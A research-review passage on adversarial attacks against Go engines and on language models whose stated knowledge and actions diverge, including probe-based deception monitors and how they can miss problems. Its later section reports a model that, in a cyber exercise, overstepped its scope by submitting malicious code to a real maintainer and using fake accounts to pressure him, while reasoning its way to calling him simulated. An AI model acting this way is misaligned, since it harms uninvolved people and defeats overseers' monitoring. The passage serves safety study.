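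Researchers can compute this exactly in small games, as *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) does with linear programming. Go has about 10^170 positions, which is far too many for an exact computation. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) proposed training an opponent to approximate b(π). The trained opponent's winnings are a lower bound on what the best opponent could win.

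They tested how close the bound comes in a large version of poker, using three simple strategies whose true worst case they could calculate. They also tried an older method, a short search guided by hand-written poker knowledge. The figures add up the losses from both seats, in multiples of the standard forced bet:

| Strategy | True worst case | Found by trained opponent | Found by poker-specific search |
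|---|---|---|---|
| Always fold | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Always call | 2.33 | 1.61 | 2.31 |
| Play at random | 8.80 | 8.71 | 5.69 |

The trained opponent missed almost a third of the possible winnings against a player who always calls, although a beginner would soon notice that habit. The older search found nearly all of those winnings but missed a third of those available against the random player. A low score can therefore mean that the search method is poorly suited to finding the weakness.

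Exploitability is also a crude measure for a game like Go. As Timbers and colleagues point out, a strong chess player who loses to one clever line has the same exploitability as a player who always resigns. They suggest measuring how much training an opponent needs to find a winning strategy. Tseng and colleagues make this precise by defining a victim's robustness as the least computing needed to train an adversary that beats it at a chosen rate without using more search than the victim. At a win rate of 50 percent, this is never more than the computing used to train the victim, because a second copy of the victim would win half the games. An attack is informative when it needs much less computing than that.

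### What a failed attack shows

A successful attack sets an upper limit on this kind of robustness, but a failed attack doesn't set a firm lower limit, because a different method might succeed with less compute. The failure shows only that one training procedure, from one starting point and with one budget, did not find a winning strategy.

Tseng and colleagues ran into this with a network they call v9, which they had trained to resist ring attacks. Two new adversaries did well against it at 512 visits but won only 4 and 5 percent of games at 4,096, and both had stopped improving. A third adversary, with several times as much training, won 42 percent of its games at 65,536 visits, though it had never trained against more than 512. The first two alone would have made v9 seem safe when it searches deeply.

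An attack that progresses slowly may still eventually work. The original cyclic adversary improved little for several hundred GPU-days and then suddenly found a strategy that worked against deep search. An adversary's starting weights also matter. One that started from the victim's own weights made no progress in 50 million training steps, although other adversaries had clearly improved by then.

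A report of a failed attack should state the method, the compute used, the starting point, and how much search the victim used. *GARIP* (2026) measures robustness by the win rate of a newly trained opponent. Its Hex agents trained for 10,000 updates and their opponents for 400, so a low win rate shows only that the agents resist a brief attack.

### Training KataGo to resist the attack

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08 percent of its training games from positions based on the cyclic attack. As players found new kinds of ring, this share grew to a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary stopped winning, but Tseng and colleagues report that further training raised its win rate from 0 back to 92 percent with only a slight change of strategy.

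The developers responded in February 2024 by adding positions from two of the newer attacks. The win rate of a cyclic attack that had won 65 percent of games at 4,096 visits fell to 3 percent, and the gift attack's win rate fell to zero. Tseng and colleagues then trained another cyclic adversary, which builds larger, oblong rings and won 75 percent of games at 4,096 visits. Training it from an earlier adversary took 293 GPU-days, less than 1 percent of the compute used to train the victim.

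For v9, the team automated this arms race. In each of nine rounds, the victim trained until it stopped improving against the latest adversary, and that adversary then trained against the improved victim. The victim played 18 percent of its games against the adversary and the rest against itself, to preserve its general strength. Defence took 282 GPU-days over the nine rounds, compared with 5,114 for the attacks. At 256 visits, each victim soon won more than 95 percent of its games against the adversary it had trained against.

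The final victim still lost to new attacks. The costs below include all of an adversary's earlier training:

| Victim | Adversary's cost, as share of victim's | Win rate at 4,096 visits | Win rate at 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | 13% | 47% | not reported |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 13% | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 9% | 75% | 56% |
| v9, ninth-round adversary | 26% | 59% | 42% |

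To check that v9 was not vulnerable only to an opponent trained alongside it, the team trained another adversary that had never played the earlier victims. This adversary started from a checkpoint that did not yet use rings, but it learned to use them. With just under 5 percent of the compute used for v9, it beat v9 in 81 percent of games at 512 visits. This is the adversary whose win rate fell to 4 percent at 4,096 visits, so the result shows that an attack using relatively little compute can beat v9 at moderate search, but it doesn't extend to deep search.

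### What the defended networks learned

The nine adversaries differed mainly in what they built inside the ring. One used a small living group, another a very large group, and the last a compact diamond. Tseng and colleagues judge that these differences hardly affect how difficult the positions are for a person, and that someone who knew how to beat one attack would almost certainly know how to beat them all. But learning to resist one variant gave the networks little protection against the next.

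The pattern of failures suggests that the networks learned corrections for particular kinds of ring rather than the general concept "this ring can be captured". If they had learned the general concept, the shape of the stones inside the ring should matter only where it affects the race to capture. Similarly, AlphaZero solved one Penrose position after practising on it but mostly failed on another. v9 beats all the earlier adversaries, but games from every previous round remained in its training data, so this is weak evidence that it learned the general concept.

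An adversary's win rate measures how reliably it can reach some weakness, not how large that weakness is, so the win rates alone do not show how narrow the corrections are. If a network judges 99 percent of ring shapes correctly, an adversary that can build any shape can still win nearly every game once it finds the remaining 1 percent. The December 2023 network's weakness may have shrunk, because the adversary that beat it built almost the same shape inside the ring every time, which suggests that few others still worked. To measure how much the network had learned, researchers would need to test it on a broad sample of rings that no adversary had selected.

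Another response is to change how agents train from the beginning. In league training, an agent practises against a growing population of opponents instead of only its current self. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that this and a related method make agents harder to exploit than one trained in a single-player version of the same game. But a newly trained opponent won 94 percent of its games against the league agent, whichever side it played. The corresponding figures against agents that had learned independently were 96 percent on one side and 91 percent on the other.

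*GARIP* instead pulls an agent towards a running average of its past strategies. This made agents harder to exploit only in games where ordinary self-play cycles, with each new strategy beating the last until an old one returns. In a small game of dropping pieces into columns, where no such cycle occurs, agents trained by ordinary self-play were the hardest to exploit. Methods that aim directly at low exploitability have beaten professionals at poker, and Tseng and colleagues suggest adapting them to Go. No published Go engine appears to have withstood a newly trained adversary.

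### Does an induced error show a missing concept?

People can also be induced to make errors. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because the arrowheads at their ends point in different directions. Someone who sees them as unequal still has the concept of length and can check with a ruler. Perhaps KataGo's failures are similar, and the adversary only prevents it from applying a concept it has.

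Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, states this argument in general terms. Competence is what a system knows, and performance is what it does when it has to use that knowledge. Babies drop their toys as though they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support. Their poor hand control had hidden what they knew. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) applies the same distinction to language models.

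Firestone recommends comparing humans and machines only after allowing for their different constraints. Some altered images make a network mistake a cat for a dog while people notice no change. When researchers designed such images to fool networks whose input passed through a model of the human retina, the altered cats also looked like dogs to people who saw them briefly, so part of the apparent difference had come from eyesight. Other differences remain even when the test is fair. Nine image networks trained to judge whether two shapes were the same performed at or near chance. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network had learned nothing significant from a million.

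KataGo's failures look more like this second case. It receives the whole board without blur, chooses from the same legal moves as a person, and has the same goal. The most plausible performance limit is time to search. Extra time clearly helps in one position that Tseng and colleagues built, a ring on an 11-by-11 board where Black is winning. Their vision transformer estimated White's chance of winning at 79.9 percent with 512 visits, but only 6.5 percent with 2,048. When they changed one stone to break the ring, the estimate was 1.7 percent even with 512 visits.

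But if lack of time were the whole problem, extra search should help a victim about as much against the adversary as against an ordinary opponent of equal strength. Tseng and colleagues used a copy of each victim, with a fixed amount of search, as the ordinary opponent. Against the strongest adversaries, the victims needed more search to win than they did against their own copies. The argument from limited time is also too permissive, because it would count a program that knew only the rules as competent in every concept of the game. With unlimited time, such a program could in principle solve Go by trying every continuation.

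A better objection on KataGo's behalf is that no human player has faced an opponent like this one. KataGo is frozen, so it cannot learn from a loss, while the adversary practises against an exact copy of it for months. Strong human players also overlook captures, and against such an opponent they might turn out to have weaknesses just as reliable. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* (Buckner, 2019) warns against a related bias, "anthropofabulation", which means scoring machines against an inflated idea of human ability.

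### Mistakes that a person would easily avoid

Tseng and colleagues propose judging a system against a person of ordinary skill who decides in its place, without hindsight. The system fails if an all-knowing observer could pick moments in a game at which that person would consistently and intentionally get a much better result. "Consistently" excludes lucky guesses, and "intentionally" excludes correct moves made for bad reasons, as when a beginner rushes to capture stones that are already dead and thereby happens to block the attack.

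None of the defended Go engines meets even a weak version of this standard. In the cyclic attacks that Tseng and colleagues illustrate, the victim could capture the adversary's group inside the ring before losing the ring. They judge from the positions that an amateur would find the right defence virtually every time, but they do not report testing a group of amateurs. Asking people to step in at a critical moment also hints to them that something is wrong. A fairer test would mix in ordinary moments and check whether people still defended only when they needed to.

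The criterion doesn't settle whether KataGo has the concept, because a system could fail it through a performance limit that people don't share. But it does weaken the comparison with illusions. A person who knows about the illusion can measure the lines, but KataGo can only check by searching, and its search often fails on rings even after millions of visits. A mistake that an amateur would avoid is a serious defect for someone who must rely on the agent, whether its source is competence or performance. The distinction matters for the repair because more search or a small adjustment may fix a performance limit, while a missing concept needs new learning.

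### From a lost game to its cause

Training rewards an adversary for winning, whatever causes the victim's mistake. Its wins are therefore consistent with all three explanations of KataGo's failure: KataGo may lack the concept, have it but not use it, or use a proxy instead.

Wins that look alike may still exploit different weaknesses. Pelrine, the team's Go expert, tried to reproduce the attack on the December 2023 network without computer help and failed more than 20 times at 512 visits. The attempt that succeeded ended with a move that threatened the ring but also had another natural purpose, which may have diverted the engine's search. The trained adversary does not seem to use this method. Either it exploits a subtler weakness or its strategy has an element that the team missed.

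The new attack on v9 raises a similar doubt. It makes the victim build a ring that includes several "bamboo joints", pairs of stones facing each other across a one-space gap. These are normally strong connections, because if the opponent plays in one half of the gap, the owner can play in the other. At the end, the adversary threatens to cut one of the joints. v9 connects it, filling the ring's last liberty, although it could have saved the ring by capturing one of many loose stones. The network may have misjudged the ring, or it may always complete a threatened joint. Researchers could test these explanations by setting up the same threat in a group that doesn't form a ring, where connecting is just as disastrous. If v9 still connected, the mistake could be explained without the ring.

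Games against the adversary are a good source of positions for such experiments because they contain many cases in which the concept and its likely proxy disagree. Researchers could take the position just before each losing move, create a version in which one stone breaks the ring, and use both in the probe and patching tests proposed for KataGo. They should use several independently trained adversaries, since each tends to produce the same shape repeatedly. A probe trained on a single adversary's games might learn to detect that shape rather than whether the ring can be captured.

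## Language-model agents that know something and act against it

A Go engine's judgement of a ring shows only in its moves and its estimate of who is winning, whereas a language model can also answer questions about its situation. Researchers therefore have three kinds of evidence that a language model knows something: a probe decodes the information from its activations, the model states it when asked, or the model acts on it. Saying that a model "knows" a fact may mean any of these, and each can occur without the others.

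### How the three come apart

A hypothetical travel-booking agent receives an email showing that the traveller's passport expired last month. If a probe decodes "the passport has expired" from the agent's activations while it books a flight abroad, the agent has decodable information that it doesn't act on. Similarly, the robot that Bhardwaj and colleagues studied kept reaching for the old target after the instruction had changed. If the agent tells the traveller that the passport is valid, a probe can decode something the agent doesn't state. Jayabahu's Gemma model likewise reported a false bit to its rival while a probe still decoded the true one.

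A correct statement doesn't show that the information was available when the agent chose the flight. When someone asks whether the passport is valid, the agent may compare the expiry date with today's date for the first time. A probe on its activations from just before the question would then find nothing, although a probe can also miss information that is present, as truth probes do when the format of a statement changes. Answering is also a behaviour, and training may shape it separately from the agent's other actions. A model with a lot of training on questions about harm may answer them well but fail to apply the same judgement during a long task.

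A model can also act on something it doesn't state. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which the structure of the input pushed a model towards wrong answers about facts it knew. The model then gave plausible justifications for those answers.

### Correct calculations and greedy choices

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, compared what a model calculates with what it then chooses. Their main task was a multi-armed bandit, in which the model has 50 presses to collect as much reward as it can from several coloured buttons. Each button gives a random reward around its own fixed average, so the model has to balance pressing the best button so far against trying others that may be better.

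A standard algorithm for this problem, called UCB (upper confidence bound), presses the button with the highest score:

score = average reward so far + √(2·ln t / n)

Here t is the total number of presses so far and n is the number of presses of that button. An untried button is given an infinite score. Suppose that after ten presses, red has averaged 0.5 over six presses and blue has returned 0.1 on its only press. Red scores 1.38 and blue 2.25, but an untried green button ranks above both. Schmied and colleagues would call green the optimal choice and blue the greedy one, because blue has the highest score among the buttons already tried.

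Gemma2 27B, a mid-sized open model, was told to write out the algorithm, calculate the scores and act on them. In 64 games, 87 percent of its calculations identified the right button. Even after a correct calculation, it made the greedy choice 58 percent of the time and the optimal choice 21 percent of the time. The paper's introduction gives the greedy share as 64 percent. In these cases the correct calculation was already in the text from which the model generated its choice, so the wrong choices were not caused by a failure to work out the answer.

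The failure is narrower than "knowing but not doing" suggests. By these definitions, the greedy and optimal choices differ only while some button remains untried, so the 58 percent mostly reflects one mistake, failing to try a new button, which the model can repeat at every step. When the model started by pressing every button once, it almost matched the algorithm.

Schmied and colleagues then applied reinforcement learning, which strengthens the reasoning and choices that earn more reward, to the smaller 2B and 9B versions of Gemma2. Regret, the reward lost compared with always pressing the best button, fell for both. The 2B model's coverage, the share of buttons it tried, fell at first but rose by 12 percent after 30,000 updates. Adding a bonus for trying new buttons during training raised coverage from 50 to 70 percent.

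They conclude that reinforcement learning narrows the gap between knowing and doing. The regret and coverage figures support this only indirectly, because more varied choices alone would raise coverage and better calculations would also lower regret. Also, the 58 percent figure comes from the 27B model, while the training results come from the two smaller ones.

### Right answers that a model almost never gives

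Schmied and colleagues did not use a probe, but Gekhman and colleagues compared one with the model's judgments of answers and the answers it generates, on the same questions. They asked three open models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, about 1,700 facts such as who wrote a book or which company made a vehicle. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers and added the correct one if it was not among them. They then scored every distinct answer by the probability that the model would generate it, by the probability that the model would reply "True" when asked whether it was correct, and with a linear probe trained on other questions.

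They define a model's knowledge of a fact, relative to one way of scoring, as

K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer)

One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58. This is a bus, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. Gemma2 9B gave these scores:

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of generating it | Probability of replying "True" | Probe |
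|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| K | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

The model usually answers "BMW". Its verdicts are better but don't separate "Volvo Buses" from "BMW Group". Only the probe ranks both correct answers above all the wrong ones.

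Across all three models and four types of fact, the probe had a higher average K than any score based on the models' outputs. The average relative gap was 40 percent, ranging from 14 percent for Llama to 57 percent for Gemma. The models' verdicts were also consistently better than their generation probabilities, so the models could recognise more than they were likely to produce.

In 9 percent of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer first even though it never appeared among the 1,000 samples. The share was 7.2 percent when counting only questions where no differently worded correct answer appeared either and the model gave the reference answer a probability below 1 percent. Gekhman and colleagues describe these as facts that the model knows perfectly but practically never generates.

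"Perfectly" is too strong, because the probe only has to rank the correct answer first. In the Volvo example, it gave every answer less than a 50 percent chance of being correct. Chance may also explain some of the stricter cases, which make up about one in eight of the questions where all 1,000 samples were wrong (56 percent of all questions). Random scores would also rank the correct answer first one time in eight if each question had seven distinct wrong answers, but far less often if it had a hundred.

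The probe also had an advantage over the model's verdicts, because it was trained on labelled answers while the model received only a prompt. Some of the 40 percent gap may reflect this training. But the probe can't simply have learned which answers the model tends to give. Its correct training examples were the model's preferred answers, so a probe that relied on that pattern would have put answers the model never gives near the bottom of its ranking.

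Using the probe to choose among the 1,000 samples raised accuracy from 21.2 to 23.7 percent. Accuracy would have reached 32.0 percent if the correct answer had always been among the samples. On many of the questions still answered wrongly, the model had generated a correct answer but the probe did not select it.

### A probe made of prompts

*Mathematical Reasoning via Intervention-Based Causal Discovery Using LLMs as Concept Mastery Simulators* (Okita, 2026) also looks for knowledge that a model has but doesn't use. Its "Interventional Capability Probe" prompts the model to assume mastery of a concept, such as a theorem, and measures how much more often the model then solves a problem. It doesn't read activations. On 67 problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 10 to 50 percent of the time, the most helpful concept raised the success rate by 21.9 percentage points, compared with 3.9 for an unrelated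 concept.

Much of that difference could be due to chance. Okita tried 3 to 15 concepts per problem, with ten attempts for each, and picked the best concept using the same attempts that measured its effect. If a model solves a problem 30 percent of the time and no concept makes a difference, the highest success rate measured among eight concepts will still be about 20 percentage points too high on average. To correct for this, Okita could choose the concept with one set of attempts and measure its effect with another.

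The full method raised accuracy on a set of competition problems from 35.8 to 69.7 percent, but it stops once a check against the known solution shows that an answer is correct. The gain shows that the model can reach more of the solutions in over 100 calls, but not that it could recognise them without the check.

Among the 2026 experiments with real activation probes, the robot study comes closest to testing whether an agent acts on the information a probe decodes. But its model produced only movements, so the researchers had no language output to compare with the probe's readings.

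### An attack on a real software maintainer

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, found a gap between what a far more capable model said and what it did. In July 2026 it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on exercises that required it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the model's usual cyber safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions beyond the scope of the exercise in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst case, described in AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI reports that no real-world harm resulted.

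During the attack, the model called its targets "personas", as if they were part of the exercise, so it may have attacked because it mistook a real person for a simulated one. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation by changing what the model was told.

On long tasks, software periodically replaces a model's earlier steps with a summary. The team took the summary from just before the model submitted the malicious code and removed wording that misleadingly suggested a simulation. They then added up to 16 clarifications stating or implying that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the exercise and that the model was on the real internet. They either let the model continue from each version for up to 50 turns, with a program imitating the internet, or asked it about the maintainer and the scope of the exercise.

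With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but its attack rate did not fall. With all 16, it continued attacking or at least prepared a further attack in 25 of 25 runs, which puts the true rate above about 89 percent with 95 percent confidence. When the team also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs, so the explicit prohibition changed its actions far more than the facts that made an attack wrong.

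Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would cause real harm. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack. The result depends partly on the wording of the question. When the team asked only whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 still showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions. A question that mentions harm may itself prompt a more cautious answer.

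The replay was also simulated, so a model that noticed this could have attacked while correctly believing that nobody would be hurt. This is unlikely to explain most of Mythos 5's attacks. In a separate evaluation with simulated tools, less than 10 percent of its runs contained written reasoning that the tool results were fabricated. The team left GPT-6 Astra out of the main comparison because 89 percent of its runs contained such reasoning.

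### What the investigation leaves open

Järviniemi and colleagues compared the models' actions with their written reasoning and their answers to questions. They found a gap between the knowledge the models stated and the knowledge they acted on. The evidence includes no probe readings, so it does not show what information the activations contained during the attack.

That leaves at least three possibilities. Mythos 5 may have represented the maintainer as a real person throughout, without this information controlling its actions. It may have worked out only when asked that the maintainer was real. Or it may have represented the maintainer as simulated during the attack and as real when answering questions.

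The written reasoning gives some support to the last two. Across the models, only 11 to 57 percent of attacking runs included any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. Mythos 5 also gave more invalid reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated than any other model in the comparison. For example, it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which many human developers also keep in their projects. All the invalid reasons the team found supported the conclusion that would let the model continue.

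Järviniemi and colleagues interrupted the runs after every turn with 16 clarifications asking about the maintainer. Mythos 5 said more and more often that the maintainer was simulated, although the evidence did not support this. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suggest that training may have favoured conclusions that let a model finish its task. If so, part of the apparent gap comes from comparing an answer given at the start with actions taken later, when the model would have answered differently. But the researchers had no access to the details of training, and written reasoning may not reflect what drives a model's actions.

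To help distinguish these possibilities, researchers could train a probe on many other tasks to recognise whether a person in an agent's task is real and uninvolved, then read it at every turn of the attack. If the reading stayed at "real", that would suggest the model had the information but didn't act on it. A drift towards "simulated" would suggest that the model's representation had changed along with its answers. The summary would stay the same throughout a run, so a probe that merely read a copy of it would not produce this drift. Researchers could then intervene to restore the reading to "real" and test whether the attack depended on the change.

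Even a decision not to attack doesn't show that a model acted on the fact that its target was real. In a wider evaluation with 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of runs. When it didn't, it mainly cited practical obstacles in its reasoning, such as a check that blocks automated accounts. Several newer Claude models attacked in at most 1 percent of runs, but they also recognised far more often that they were being tested for alignment, meaning whether a model acts as its developers intend. They may have held back because they recognised a test, a proxy that would fail in a real task, rather than because the attack would harm someone.

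### When decoding is enough

For some purposes, it may not matter whether a model uses the information that a probe reads. A probe that warns of deception is useful if its readings reliably accompany deception, just as a doctor can diagnose an infection from a rash that didn't cause it. Tiwari and colleagues' truth probe was accurate even though the direction it read did not determine most of the model's answers.

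Such a monitor could catch problems that ordinary tests miss. Barez and colleagues argue that methods based on behaviour, such as training on human feedback and searching for harmful outputs, are not robust against a model that only appears aligned. Monitoring the model's written reasoning can also miss problems. Järviniemi and colleagues note that Anthropic found one of its monitors would probably have missed a similar incident, because the model's invalid reasoning made its actions look justified.

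The argument for monitoring is sound, but it requires the probe to work on new inputs, where deception probes have a mixed record. In the stress tests by von Klinski and colleagues, the probe that had mostly learned to detect obedience misranked 89.5 percent of pairs of true and false answers. Their improved probe misranked only 2.4 percent on the unfamiliar test with characters.

Even the 2.4 percent figure isn't enough to predict how many false alarms a monitor would raise, because that also depends on the warning threshold and on how rare deception is. Suppose 1 message in 1,000 is deceptive, and a monitor flags 90 percent of deceptive messages and 1 percent of honest ones. In 100,000 messages it would flag 90 deceptive and 999 honest ones, so only about 8 percent of its warnings would be correct. If unfamiliar topics raised the false-alarm rate to 5 percent, less than 2 percent of its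 warnings would be correct. People could still use such a monitor to choose messages for a closer check, but its warnings alone would be weak evidence of deception.

Whether a model uses the information a probe reads can also affect how long the probe stays reliable. If the model needs accurate information in some direction to do its task, further training is more likely to keep that information accurate. Information the model doesn't use may change or disappear. This is a reason to retest a monitor after every update, but it doesn't justify rejecting probes that read unused information.

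A deception probe might also have missed the attack on the maintainer. Deception in the usual sense requires the model to say something it represents as false. When Mythos 5 wrote in its reasoning that the maintainer was simulated, it may have represented this as true. If so, even a perfect deception probe would not have flagged the statement, though it might have flagged the fake accounts. A probe for "this person is real" would also have failed, because it would have read the same mistaken conclusion.

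### Forecasting what an agent will do

Forecasting an agent's actions usually requires more than decoding. In familiar conditions, correlation can be enough. The probes on the Sokoban agent predicted its route before it moved, and those predictions would have been useful even if nobody had tested whether the agent followed the decoded plan. But a forecaster often needs to know what an agent will do in a new situation or after it receives new information, and that depends on which information controls the agent's actions.

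Someone who added 16 clarifications and then asked Mythos 5 about the maintainer would usually have been told that an attack would harm a real person. They might have predicted from that answer that the model would stop, but it did not stop in any of the 25 runs. A perfect probe for "the maintainer is real" would have led to the same mistake if the model represented the fact without acting on it.

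Changing the input and observing the action gave a better guide. Wu tested KataGo this way and found that its predictions stayed the same when the superko rule changed. For Mythos 5, adding facts about the maintainer made no difference to the attack rate, but adding a prohibition as well cut it to 12 percent. A forecaster could reasonably expect a clear prohibition to work better than more information in a similar task. But with only 25 runs, the true attack rate under the prohibition could be from about 3 to 31 percent, and every run started from the same incident.
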